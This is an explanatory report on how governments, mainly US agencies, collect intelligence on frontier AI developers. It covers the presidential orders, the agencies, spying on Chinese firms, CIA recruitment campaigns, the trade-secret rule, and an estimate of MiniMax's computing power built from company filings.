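# How governments collect intelligence on frontier AI developers

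## What governments want to know about AI developers, and which agencies collect it

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level yet reached. The best known are American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google) and Chinese (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI). National security agencies try to learn how far these companies have progressed, because the models can help with hacking, weapons research and military planning, and because a government that hears of an advance late has less time to respond. Agencies learn about foreign developers by spying, reading what they publish and testing the models they release. Governments mostly ask domestic developers for information, since the law restricts spying on a country's own companies.

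Most of this work is secret. The public record consists of presidential orders, speeches, a few published assessments, test reports and leaks to the press. A presidential order is good evidence of what the president wanted agencies to look for, but it doesn't show what they found. A speech by an agency head is a claim made to an audience, and it may not be accurate. Much of the other writing on the subject is inference from the agencies' general powers.

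### The questions

No US agency has published its list of questions about AI developers. The closest public equivalent is a definition in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which now governs AI in American defence and intelligence work. In it, President Trump ordered collection across the "AI technology stack", which he defined as several layers: chips, servers, cloud services and networks; data pipelines; the models; the security around them; and the applications that run on top. An agency working through those layers would have to ask roughly the following questions.

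Governments want to know what unreleased models can do. A developer usually finishes a model some time before releasing it, and may keep some models inside the company, so public test scores lag behind its newest models. Governments have reason to ask this about domestic developers too. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, quoted in IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, the Trump administration argued that because the United States leads in AI, the dangers found in its best models probably show what its adversaries will soon have.

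*How much computing power does the developer have?* A company's chips limit how large a model it can train and how many copies it can run. They also leave physical traces, such as buildings, power lines and shipments. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from the research organisation RAND, includes compute footprints and energy use among the signs outsiders could use to follow progress.

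Governments want to know which training methods a developer has found, because two companies with the same chips can get very different results if one has a better method. An analyst who knows the chip count but nothing about the methods can overestimate or underestimate what the developer is able to build. A method may be short enough to write down in a few pages or for one engineer to remember. In the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, President Biden (2024) used the term "critical technical artifacts" for information that would make a model's capabilities much cheaper to recreate. His main example was the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, but in some cases training data and code also count.

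The newest question is how much of a developer's research AI now does. If models carry out a large share of it, the developer's pace could change faster than a yearly assessment can follow. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, makes recommendations for that situation. One of the headings IFP lists is that intelligence agencies should improve their collection and analysis on foreign AI development, which implies that Fist, Khan and colleagues think current collection falls short.

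Governments also want to know who else has access to a model. A model that only its developer can use poses a different problem from one that an army uses or a thief has copied. The US government has asked American companies this question too. On 12 June 2026 it imposed an export control that forced Anthropic to cut off access to its two most powerful models, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group and let the government vet its partners one by one.

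### From a question to an assessment

Intelligence services sort information by how they obtain it. Human intelligence comes from recruited agents, defectors and other contacts who are willing to talk. Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and from access to computer networks. Open-source intelligence, which has nothing to do with open-source software, comes from published or commercially available material such as research papers, company filings and job advertisements. Geospatial intelligence comes from satellite pictures and maps, and can show a data centre under construction. For AI, governments have two further sources that do not fit these categories well. They can run a model and measure what it does, and they can hold regular exchanges with a company or a foreign intelligence service, known as liaison.

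If the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and defence policy, wants to know how far a Chinese developer's best unreleased model trails the best American one, the question must first be included among the president's intelligence priorities. Officials translate these into the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, a ranking of topics that agencies use to divide staff and money. Agencies give topics near the bottom little more than spare capacity.

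Collection managers then break the question into parts that particular collectors can answer. In this invented case, imagery analysts might estimate a data centre's power supply from its cooling equipment. A case officer might ask a contact when the training run began, while signals analysts look for messages about chip purchases. Each sends back raw reports, which record one source's claim on one date and how the source learned it. Raw reports are often wrong. For example, the contact may be boasting or may have heard the story third-hand.

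Analysts compare the reports and write an assessment. They express probability in a fixed vocabulary called estimative language ("likely", "almost certainly") and state separately how much confidence they have in the evidence. For the largest questions, the National Intelligence Council, which works under the Director of National Intelligence, combines the agencies' views in a National Intelligence Estimate. Agencies that disagree can record their dissent in it. Policymakers read the result and ask further questions.

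All this takes time, which is a serious handicap when tracking AI. In *Intelligence Innovation*, Usher, Kurata and colleagues (2024) warned that without significant changes US intelligence risks surprise, failure and a loss of relevance, because technology now changes faster than the institutions that monitor it. Their organisation, the Special Competitive Studies Project, advocates for American competitiveness in AI, so one would expect it to find the agencies slow. But the mismatch is real, because an estimate that takes half a year to agree may describe a model that the developer has already replaced.

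### Who collects

American intelligence agencies developed around different types of source, and none has sole responsibility for AI developers. Congress created the CIA in 1947, mainly to coordinate and evaluate foreign intelligence. The NSA followed in 1952 to unify code-breaking and interception, and the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1961 to unify military intelligence, as Usher and colleagues recount. A question about a single Chinese company therefore involves several agencies. The table lists the most relevant bodies, and its third column is partly inference from each body's general role.

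| US body | Main role | What it can add on AI developers | Nearest British counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | Human intelligence abroad; analysis from all sources | People with access to foreign developers, their suppliers and officials | Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Signals intelligence; protection of sensitive government systems | Foreign communications and networks; classified tests of models' hacking ability | Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) |
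| Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) | Counterintelligence and federal crime at home | Foreign spying on American developers | MI5, the Security Service |
| Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) | Military intelligence | Foreign armed forces' use of AI | Defence Intelligence, in the Ministry of Defence |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) | Priorities and coordination for the 18 agencies and offices of the intelligence community | Joint assessments | Joint Intelligence Organisation, in the Cabinet Office |
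| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Tests of AI models, in the Commerce Department | Measured capabilities of models that it can run | AI Security Institute (UK AISI) |

The British agencies correspond only loosely to their American counterparts. The FBI is a police force as well as a security service, whereas MI5 officers cannot make arrests. The CIA collects intelligence and does all-source analysis, but MI6 leaves most of that analysis to other parts of government. Britain has no Director of National Intelligence. Its Joint Intelligence Organisation writes assessments for ministers but lacks the American director's formal powers over priorities and budgets.

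CAISI and UK AISI, which are not spy agencies, learn about a model by testing it, with the developer's cooperation if the model is not public. In 2024 Biden made CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, the government's main point of contact with private developers for voluntary testing. He assigned classified tests of offensive cyber capability to the NSA's AI Security Center and nuclear testing to the Energy Department. This spread knowledge of the same model across three departments. Two years later the division of labour still looks unsettled from outside, since another of IFP's August 2026 recommendations is that the White House should set clear roles for the agencies that deal with AI.

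### The orders to collect on foreign AI

Three presidential documents issued since 2024 relate to intelligence collection, and each has a different target. One, a memorandum Biden signed on 24 October 2024, gave National Security Council staff and ODNI 90 days to review the intelligence priorities so that agencies would get better at identifying "foreign intelligence threats to the United States AI ecosystem" and to related sectors such as chip-making. That passage targets foreign spies and does not cover the capabilities of upcoming Chinese models.

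The published passage of the order requires only a review and recommendations, but Bloomberg Government's *White House Tasks US Intel Agencies With Hunting Down AI Theft* (2024) reported that Biden had designated collection on competitors' operations against the American AI sector a top intelligence priority. The classified annex may contain a stronger instruction, but that is a guess. The 90-day deadline passed on 22 January 2025, two days after Biden left office, and neither administration has published the result.

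The White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 recommends that agencies collect intelligence on "foreign frontier AI projects" that may affect national security. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) quoted this line in their response to the plan. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* lists the Energy Department, CAISI and the National Security Council among the bodies that were to assess what such projects mean for the United States. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the plan is not formally binding. It signalled what the White House wanted, but an agency head could have ignored it without breaking an order.

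In June 2026, Trump issued a binding memorandum that rescinded and replaced Biden's. In it, he directed the Director of National Intelligence to "prioritize the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies". The order covers the whole technology stack, the uses of AI, and foreign "AI governance and policies" that threaten American security or competitiveness. He also told the Secretary of State to draw up a strategy for sharing the findings with allies. The memorandum is the clearest public evidence that the US government has formally ordered its agencies to study foreign AI. Its neighbouring paragraphs, on buying AI models and on partnerships with companies, set deadlines of 120 days. The paragraph on collection sets no deadline and requires no public report, so outsiders have no set date for checking whether anything has changed.

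A speech by the CIA's director that same month has served as further evidence, but it supports less than some accounts suggest. In *Remarks as Prepared for Delivery by Central Intelligence Agency Director John Ratcliffe*, John Ratcliffe (2026) told a conference of Amazon's cloud business on 30 June that on taking office he had made clear "emerging technologies was right up there with China as our top priority". AFP's report in The Straits Times describes the priority as *tracking* emerging technologies. The prepared text has no such word there, and the passages that follow are mostly about how the CIA buys and uses technology, including faster purchasing, an office for dealing with companies, and better handling of data.

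Some of the changes Ratcliffe described could still help collection. FedScoop's *CIA restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI* reports that the agency raised its Center for Cyber Intelligence to a mission centre, the CIA's term for a unit built around one subject or region, and took open-source work out of its former digital directorate. Foreign developers keep their methods on computer networks, so a stronger cyber arm could plausibly help the CIA collect them, though Ratcliffe did not name developers as a target. He was more direct about the rivalry with China. According to Infobae's *El jefe de la CIA reveló cómo Estados Unidos le está ganando* (2026), he said in a July conversation at the Army War College that a Chinese technological lead like Huawei's in 5G mobile networks would be a real problem. That explains why the CIA would want to watch Chinese developers. How many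 officers do so, and how well they succeed, is secret.

### What a wrong estimate costs

Underestimating a rival's AI leaves a government unprepared. Officials who believe the rival's models are a year behind may put off defending networks against attacks those models can already help to mount, or rely on export controls the rival has found a way around. The nearest precedents come from nuclear weapons. After India and Pakistan tested nuclear devices in 1998, a review under Admiral David Jeremiah recommended that intelligence agencies watch weapons programmes more closely and share more information with one another. Usher and colleagues cite the review as a case of a foreign crisis forcing reform.

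Overestimating a rival does harm because of how a government responds. In the late 1950s, American forecasters predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have a large lead in long-range missiles. By 1961, satellite pictures showed that it had far fewer than expected, but the United States had already expanded its own programme. In her essay in the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps explains this with an idea from the political scientist Robert Jervis. States that cannot tell whether a rival's new capability is defensive assume the worst and build up, and the rival does the same. She expects AI to make this harder to avoid, because much of a developer's progress is in data, private code and computing clusters, which are harder to count than missiles.

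The same collection contains two accounts of where such a spiral could lead. Karl Mueller examines preventive attack, meaning strikes, sabotage or cyberattacks to halt a rival's AI programme. He argues that leaders' beliefs about the rival matter more to that decision than how fast it is actually advancing. If he is right, a mistaken assessment could be as dangerous as a real breakthrough. Miles Brundage worries about safety at home. He notes that in 2025 the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed the company to relax its safeguards if competitors did so. An inflated report of Chinese progress could encourage companies to relax them.

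James Fearon, another contributor, thinks the fear of falling behind is exaggerated. Nuclear-armed states can still destroy one another, so in his view even a large lead in AI would not let one of them conquer or safely coerce another, and governments have less reason to take extreme measures against a rival that seems about to win. If he is right, it is less dangerous for one nuclear power to underestimate another's AI capabilities. His argument applies much less to small groups that might use AI to build biological weapons, which he considers the greater danger. A government that misjudged what a widely available model can do would have no deterrent against such groups.

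## Human sources and intercepted communications

Spying can reveal information that a foreign developer never publishes, such as the test scores of a model still in training or an executive's private promises to a ministry. In their August 2026 report for the Institute for Progress, Fist and colleagues recommended that the CIA, NSA and FBI dedicate resources to six kinds of Chinese target: regulators, AI developers' executives, research leads and computer systems, the IT companies that serve those developers, and chip companies. The list is the most specific public account of where the useful information is likely to be, but it comes from outside government and is not evidence of whom the agencies already spy on.

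### What each target could reveal

Regulators hold the information that developers have had to disclose to the state. Their files could show which models a company is about to release and what officials have asked for in return for approval. But officials know only what the company has told them, and companies have reason to understate a model's capabilities when seeking approval and to overstate them when seeking subsidies.

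Executives know a company's budget, release schedule and customers, including any in the armed forces, so they are good sources on its intentions. They are less reliable on what its next model will be able to do, because much of their job is persuading investors and officials that the model will be impressive. They may make the same claims in phone calls that a government intercepts.

Research leads know which training methods worked. The Institute for Progress report distinguishes the engineering needed to run experiments from "research taste", the judgement of which experiments are worth trying. A research lead who talks to a case officer could reveal a developer's research direction months before there are any results to steal. But a lead may know little about other teams' projects, and a case officer who cannot follow the technical conversation will miss important follow-up questions.

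A developer's computer systems contain its code, training logs, internal test scores and staff messages. Fist and colleagues list facts that American developers mostly keep to themselves, such as how a company divides its computing power between training, experiments and paying customers, which research tasks it has handed to AI, and how much more capable its internal models are than its public ones. The same facts would be worth having about Chinese developers. An intruder in a developer's network could learn many of them at once, but only until an administrator fixed the vulnerability that let the intruder in.

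Even a complete copy of the files would leave gaps, because engineers don't write down everything they know. A log may show that a training run failed and the next one succeeded, but not what the team changed or why. Part of the skill is recognising early that a run is going wrong. An agency holding the code might therefore be unable to judge how quickly the team could repeat its success, or whether that success depended on two people who have since left, while someone who works there could explain.

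IT service companies run cloud accounts, software and networks for many customers, so one intrusion can give an attacker a way into several developers' systems. Fist and colleagues, writing about defence, note that attackers frequently break into such providers to reach thousands of other organisations. A provider's own records would mostly show accounts, traffic and rented capacity, with little about the purpose of the work and nothing about a developer that runs its own data centres.

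Chip companies know how many AI chips they can make, how many are defective and who has ordered them. Analysts could use this information to roughly estimate the most computing power that Chinese developers can get at home, but the estimate would leave out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. To fill that gap, Fist and colleagues want agencies to combine intercepts and human sources with satellite images, infrared sensing and supply-chain accounts, much as they track nuclear material in support of international inspectors. Chips are harder to track in that they emit no radiation and a developer can use them from another country.

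### Obstacles inside China

The CIA has had serious trouble keeping sources in China. Starting in 2010, the United States lost a string of spies there during a two-year Chinese counterintelligence campaign, according to CNN's *CIA pitches Chinese military officers on helping the US in new video* (Cohen, 2026). Reuters, citing earlier reports, says China killed or imprisoned numerous sources between 2010 and 2012 (*CIA makes new push to recruit Chinese military officers as informants*, The Straits Times). Neither article gives an official count.

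The sources the CIA lost might by now have risen to senior posts in ministries, state companies or the army. A replacement recruited in 2020 would have had much less time to rise that far. The losses did not include a network inside today's newest developers, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which did not exist until a decade later.

Accounts of the recovery conflict. Cohen reports that US officials have indicated the CIA has made progress in rebuilding. China's Ministry of State Security, which runs both foreign spying and counterintelligence, claims to have dealt the CIA's networks a "fatal blow" in recent years, according to *From military targets to businesses, CIA is aiming to leave almost nothing* in the state-owned tabloid Global Times. Each service would like potential informants to believe its version, since a Chinese engineer deciding whether to contact the CIA will want to know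 if other informants have been caught.

Surveillance makes it dangerous for intelligence officers to meet their sources. Chinese intelligence officers asked contractors for an AI program that would produce instant dossiers on people of interest in Beijing's embassy district, according to internal memos described in a New York Times article that The Japan Times (2023) carried. The program would have used cameras, car number plates, phone data and contacts to analyse people's habits and find their weaknesses. The memos are good evidence of what the officers wanted but weaker evidence that the program worked. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in Axios' *Tech race with China is top intel priority, deputy CIA director says* (2025) that Cold War methods of handling human sources were becoming much harder to use, partly because of adversaries' surveillance technology.

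Officers could avoid the cameras by meeting sources abroad, but China restricts travel by some AI staff, which limits the opportunities. These conditions favour hacking computer networks and using sources who volunteer online, because neither requires an officer to meet anyone in person.

### The recruitment videos

The CIA has openly advertised for volunteers. In 2024 it published text-only videos in Mandarin, Farsi and Korean explaining how to contact it. On 1 May 2025 it released two dramatised films in Mandarin, one about a senior Chinese official who fears for his family and one about a junior official whose work benefits only his superiors. A CIA official told Bloomberg that the agency hoped to obtain technological secrets as well as military, cyber and economic ones, according to *CIA Boosts Social Media Campaign to Recruit Chinese Officials* (2025).

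A third film, released in February 2026, shows an army officer contacting the agency after watching political loyalists replace his colleagues. The accompanying Chinese text also asks for information on science and advanced technology, according to Antena 3's *CIA încearcă să recruteze spioni dintre militarii lui Xi Jinping, pe YouTube*. None of the three main characters is an AI researcher. The campaign seems to target the party and the army first, though the agency would also welcome an AI developer's employee.

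Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that the two films of May 2025 drew more than 5 million views in a day on YouTube and X. Views are a poor measure of recruitment, since China blocks most American social media and anyone elsewhere can watch. Global Voices' *The CIA is trying to recruit Chinese spies for the US government* (2025) reported that many Chinese people found the films unappealing even when they shared the anxieties shown in them. But the CIA does not need to persuade most viewers, because a handful of well-placed volunteers would justify the cost.

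It is unclear whether the CIA's videos have recruited any sources. In CBS News' *CIA releases new video aiming to recruit Chinese military officers*, the agency claimed that its earlier videos had "inspired new sources" but declined to give figures. An official argued that the CIA would not make more videos if they did not work. This argument is weak, because an agency might continue a cheap campaign in the hope of results, or to make Chinese counterintelligence suspect Chinese officials. The Washington Times (2026) reported the following month that it was not known whether the videos had recruited any party or army members.

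### Claims about companies

On 8 September 2026, Ellis told a cybersecurity conference in Washington that Chinese companies in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology were legitimate targets for espionage. He said valuable information about these technologies is found in the private sector, or the closest thing China has to one, rather than where political or military secrets are kept, according to Digi24's *China, desemnată oficial țintă pentru spionajul american. Anunțul adjunctului CIA*, which relays a New York Times report. This is the clearest official statement that the CIA wants information held by Chinese AI companies. Ellis did not name any companies or describe any operations.

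Defense One (2026) reported in April that, according to Ellis, the CIA had doubled its foreign intelligence reporting on technology, which can cover subjects such as semiconductors and cloud computing. Twice as many reports need not contain twice as much knowledge, and part of the increase could come from giving a higher priority to information the agency was already receiving. The CIA's hiring may be more telling. At the September conference, Ellis described its incoming class of operations officers, the people who recruit and run agents, as the largest in 20 years, according to MeriTalk's *CIA Seeks More Technical Workforce for China Tech Race*. Those officers will take years to train and place, and he did not say how many will work on China.

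On 11 September, a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson replied by accusing US intelligence agencies of large-scale cyber espionage around the world, according to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026). The statement names no hacked AI developer and gives no date or technical evidence, so it does not show that the NSA has broken into one. A day earlier, a commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng, *三问美国情报头子* (2026), had criticized Washington for making spying accusations without solid proof, a criticism that also applies to the ministry's statement.

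### Weighing an official's word

Much of what the public hears about secret collection is asserted without evidence. In a hypothetical case, an unnamed US official might tell a reporter that a Chinese developer trained its newest model on smuggled American chips and supplies the Chinese army, but offer nothing to support either claim.

An official's claim depends on its exact wording. "Trained on smuggled chips" is a much stronger claim than "tried to buy" them, and supplying an army could mean anything from providing a public chatbot to building a custom targeting system. It also matters whether the official read the intelligence report or heard a colleague summarise it, and what motive the source might have. Someone who wants tighter export controls would find the story useful even if it were false.

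As a rough example, suppose an outsider thinks there is a 40% chance that a developer used smuggled chips, and officials then say that it did. She guesses that they would say this 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false, through honest error or a wish to influence policy. Officials are therefore three times as likely to make the claim if it is true, so her odds rise from 2:3 to 2:1, a probability of about 67%. If a second official repeats the claim after reading the same intelligence report, her estimate should hardly change, because both officials are relying on the same source.

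She can infer little from the lack of published evidence, since an agency with an excellent source inside the company would hide the evidence to protect that person. She should give more weight to evidence that people without security clearances can check, such as a smuggling prosecution, shipping records or photographs of the servers. The claim about the army needs its own evidence, because proof that the chips were smuggled would not establish who uses the model.

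An accusation is easier to assess when agencies put their names to it. On the day of Ellis's speech, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency publicly accused several leading Chinese AI companies of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of another, often stronger, model. They dated the practice to at least 2024 and called it central to how these companies develop models, as UDN's *因應中國雙重威脅 CIA：AI半導體中企成情報目標* reports. American developers can compare the accusation with their own records of suspicious use, but they can't determine from those records how important distillation was to the finished Chinese models. The agencies would need to know how the companies trained their models to establish that, and an outsider can't tell whether they do or are inferring distillation's importance from the scale of the activity.

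### The case for a joint organisation

As well as changing whom the agencies target, Fist and colleagues propose a single organisation for Chinese technology targets. Staff from the CIA, NSA and FBI would work in one place under common leadership, with shared computer systems and the same access rights. If a human source mentioned the code name of a training run, for example, signals analysts at the next desk could search their intercepts for it, and a counterintelligence officer could check whether the source might be working for Beijing. If the staff worked in separate agencies, each step could require a formal request.

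Fist and colleagues would also let specialists across these agencies, and in military and satellite intelligence, read all the raw reporting on Chinese technology targets. Analysts often see a finished summary, whose writer may have cut a technical detail without recognising its importance. The aim is "indications and warning", the intelligence term for spotting signs of danger early. These dangers include an imminent risk from a Chinese model, evasion of chip controls and broken promises on safety. They also recommend contracting private AI specialists to help interpret the material.

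There is a good argument for passing warnings between agencies quickly. Fist and colleagues estimate that Chinese models trail the best American ones by about eight months, and that Chinese organisations will be able to deploy a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos widely by the end of 2026. A three-month delay in passing on a warning would use up more than a third of such a lead. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former CIA officer, makes a broader criticism in The Wire China's *Nicholas Eftimiades on Why the U.S. Doesn’t Get Spying on China Right* (2026), where he argues that Washington has lacked a clear strategy for intelligence on China.

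The main drawback of sharing reports more widely is the risk to sources. A raw report often contains details, such as who attended a meeting, that could identify the source. Every additional reader might leak or sell it, and American officials say that Chinese agencies work hard to recruit current and former US employees, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times. After the losses of 2010–2012, a case officer has good reason to resist sharing a source's reports with analysts in half a dozen agencies. One compromise would be to open most intercepted material to all the specialists and keep reports from human sources within a smaller group. That would lose some of the benefit, since a human source's report could contain the technical detail an outside expert might notice.

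It is also unclear how much of the proposal would be new. The CIA has had a China Mission Center since 2021, and the 2026 intelligence legislation published by the Senate Intelligence Committee (2025) includes a section on a strategy for coordinating and sharing intelligence about critical and emerging technologies. Fist and colleagues give no example of a warning that failed because agencies kept their reports separate. Any such example would probably be secret, so its absence doesn't count heavily against their case, but it means the case relies on plausibility.

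Finally, they ask for a classified national security memorandum to start these changes. It could include details that Trump's public order of June 2026 lacks, such as named companies, deadlines and access rights for specific analysts. Wider access for people who understand AI looks like the most valuable of the three proposals. An agency could try it with a few dozen analysts before relocating any staff.

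### The rule on trade secrets

In 2014, President Obama issued a directive that forbids US agencies from collecting foreign companies' private commercial information or trade secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage. President Biden reaffirmed the restriction in 2022 in Executive Order 14086. In its reply to Ellis, published in Xinhua's *商务部新闻发言人就美国中情局高官公开表示对中国开展间谍活动答记者问* (2026), China's commerce ministry cited both documents and accused Washington of ignoring its own limits.

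The restriction depends on the purpose of collection. Suppose the NSA copies a Chinese developer's training method to warn the president about what the Chinese army may soon be able to do. That collection serves national security, which earlier administrations treated as a legitimate reason to spy. The rule forbids copying the same method to give it to an American developer so that the company can sell a better product. So the commerce ministry is wrong if it means that a company can never be a lawful target under American policy.

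The rule is harder to apply when intelligence serves mixed purposes. American developers also supply the armed forces, and intelligence that leads to tighter export controls may help them commercially even if no agency gives them any documents. Axios described the CIA's top priority in 2025 as helping US companies keep "a decisive technological advantage" in AI and other fields. Read literally, that comes close to the purpose the rule forbids, but the words about helping companies are Axios's paraphrase, and Ellis may have meant protecting them from theft.

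Western officials also justify targeting Chinese companies on the grounds that businesses under Communist Party rule are less independent than those in the United States or most of Europe. This may justify watching a company for signs of what the state is planning, but not giving the company's secrets to an American competitor. The Obama administration tried to get China to accept the same distinction, and in 2015 the two governments agreed to refrain from economic espionage. Washington later accused Beijing of breaking the agreement. Outsiders can't easily check American compliance, because the collection requests that show why an agency wanted a particular file are classified.

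## Open-source intelligence on Chinese developers

The Hong Kong stock exchange's website has some of the information that an intelligence agency might hope to steal from a Chinese AI developer. Zhipu, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai, and MiniMax, from Shanghai, both listed there in January 2026 and now have to publish accounts. Other developers publish research papers, advertise jobs and sell to public bodies that announce their purchases. Open-source analysts combine these sources, and anyone can check their work, unlike an anonymous official's claim about a secret report. But developers choose much of what they publish, and most of it comes out late.

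### Papers, model cards and job advertisements

A technical paper is usually the best public source on how a developer trained a model. Many Chinese developers publish one when they release a model, along with a model card, a shorter document that lists the model's size, uses and test scores. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, drew on such papers when he told a congressional committee how Chinese developers make do with fewer chips. DeepSeek, for example, devised "sparse attention", which reduces the computation and memory a model needs, and Zhipu later adopted it. Moonshot AI built one of its Kimi models to run on 4-bit numbers, a less precise format that makes the model cheaper to operate. An analyst who reads these papers in order of publication can trace a method from one company to the next.

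By the time a paper comes out, the training run is over and the company may be months into the next one. Developers also tend to leave out failed experiments and the sources of their training data, and they choose which test scores to report. Chan argues that distillation can't fully explain Chinese progress, because the papers contain innovations that American researchers recognise as genuine. These innovations are good evidence of skill, but the papers don't establish how much any one model owes to distillation, since a company that had copied an American model's outputs would be unlikely to report it.

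Job advertisements can appear earlier than papers, because companies hire people before the work is done. Epoch AI, an organisation that measures trends in AI, read postings from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Zhipu, ByteDance and Alibaba for *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings*. It concluded that the companies still relied on Nvidia's chips but were exploring Chinese alternatives. An advertisement for an engineer who can move training code to Huawei chips shows what the company wants to do, though it may never manage it. Some postings also stay online long after the job has gone.

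Job advertisements can help check a company's claims. Zhipu, which trades in English as Knowledge Atlas Technology, claimed in its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* that its models ran about as efficiently on Chinese chips as on the best foreign ones. If so, Chinese developers should be advertising for fewer engineers who know Nvidia's software. Continued demand for those engineers would not disprove the claim, however, because it was about running finished models, and a company might still want Nvidia chips for training.

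### Company accounts

Stock-exchange documents are more reliable about money than most of what a developer publishes, because auditors check the annual accounts and directors can be punished for false statements. The exchange doesn't vouch for the documents' accuracy, and both it and the regulator disclaim responsibility on the cover of MiniMax's *Post Hearing Information Pack*, a document that companies must publish before listing. Auditors don't test technical claims either. Knowledge Atlas Technology published its audited spending in the same document as a claim that a design change had halved the cost of deploying its model with no loss of performance.

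Even accurate financial accounts can mislead. Zhipu's capital expenditure fell by 84% in 2025, from 462 million yuan to 75 million, because it switched from leasing computing equipment, which it recorded as capital expenditure, to buying computing as a service, which it did not. The fall could be mistaken for a cutback, but Zhipu's research and development (R&D) spending rose by 45% to 3,180 million yuan in the same year.

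That increase is misleading too. According to GMT8 Press' *Wisdom Map submits application* (2025), Zhipu's prospectus reported R&D spending of 1,595 million yuan for the first half of 2025. Subtracting this from the annual total leaves about 1,586 million for the second half, so spending levelled off during the year, although the headline figure suggests rapid growth. Outsiders could not have seen this at the time, because the prospectus came out in December with figures to June and the annual results followed in 2026.

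Companies can also withhold the names intelligence analysts most want. MiniMax has no training clusters of its own. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* notes that MiniMax names Alibaba as one of its cloud suppliers, but that its prospectus identifies others, some of them based in Singapore, only by letter. The prospectus shows that MiniMax rents computing power abroad, but not which chips it uses there.

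### A worked estimate: MiniMax's computing power

MiniMax hasn't published how many AI chips it used for research in 2025, but its documents allow a rough calculation.

The first input is money. MiniMax's *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026), a circular sent to shareholders in August 2026, reports that the company spent $252.8 million on R&D in 2025. MiniMax had to issue the circular because Alibaba, which sells it cloud computing, owns about 11% of its shares, and the exchange requires extra disclosure about deals with large shareholders.

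The circular does not show how much of this went on computing. MiniMax's listing documents itemised research computing, but they came out before the company could have had full-year figures. MiniMax says it expects its future R&D spending to go mainly on cloud services. Zhipu's accounts show that even if its entire payroll counted as research, 57% of its R&D budget would be left for computing and other costs. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* found that computing cost each company more than everything else combined. A reasonable middle guess for computing's share is therefore 70%, within a range of 55% to 85%.

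The second input is the hourly rental price of a chip, which comes from a research paper. In June 2025 MiniMax reported that one stage of training its M1 model used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for three weeks, at a rental cost of $534,700. (The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia altered to comply with American export rules.) Three weeks is 504 hours, so MiniMax was paying about $2.07 per chip per hour. Prices differ between suppliers, so the estimate uses a range of $1.50 to $2.50.

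Dividing MiniMax's computing budget by the hourly price gives the number of chip-hours it could afford. Dividing that by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the number of chips it could have run continuously.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of R&D spent on computing | 55% | 70% | 85% |
| Computing budget | $139 million | $177 million | $215 million |
| Price per chip-hour | $2.50 | $2.07 | $1.50 |
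| Chip-hours | 56 million | 85 million | 143 million |
| Chips running all year | 6,300 | 9,800 | 16,400 |

MiniMax's research budget would thus have paid for roughly 10,000 H800 chips, with a plausible range of 6,000 to 16,000. The range is a judgement with no exact probability. The table's low end combines the lowest share with the highest price, and its high end does the reverse, so both ends are less likely than the middle. But the table also leaves out some sources of error. For example, cloud bills cover storage and networking as well as chips, which would make the true number of chips lower. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* describes a more careful method for larger companies, in which a computer draws thousands of combinations of plausible inputs and the researchers report the interval that holds the middle 90% of results.

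MiniMax's payments to Alibaba, $75.9 million in 2025, provide a partial check on these estimates. At the same price, that would rent about 4,200 H800s all year, under half the middle estimate. If that estimate is right, other suppliers must have provided most of the research computing. Their share may be even larger, because the Alibaba contract also covers serving MiniMax's customers.

An analyst who had only the M1 paper would have badly underestimated MiniMax's R&D spending. The $534,700 that MiniMax reported was about 0.2% of its R&D spending that year. It covered one stage of one model's training and left out the base model, the failed attempts and all the other research. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimated the cost of training the models that MiniMax and Zhipu had released and compared it with what the companies had disclosed about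 research computing. Final training runs accounted for less than half of R&D compute spending at both companies, as they had at OpenAI in 2024.

A low published training cost is weak evidence to a government that a developer can do without much computing power, because the figure may leave out the experiments that came before the final training run. Companies that are catching up might need fewer experiments, since they can learn from the leaders. MiniMax did spend a larger share on final runs, but Zhipu did not, and Epoch AI considers three companies too few to settle the question.

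The circular also contains forward-looking information, which is rare for an open source. MiniMax's purchases from Alibaba in the first half of 2026 came to $75.6 million, almost as much as in all of 2025. At 2025 prices, that would rent about 8,400 chips, twice as many as in 2025. However, prices may have risen, because Zhipu reported a shortage of computing power from February 2026.

MiniMax asked shareholders to let it spend up to $300 million with Alibaba in 2026 and up to $500 million in 2028, though actual spending could be well below these limits. MiniMax also raised money in July and intends to put about $1.6 billion of it into AI infrastructure and model research by the end of 2027. That comes to $92.6 million a month on top of existing spending, more than four times its average monthly R&D spending in 2025. If MiniMax carries out the plan, an estimate based on its 2025 accounts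 will soon be far too low.

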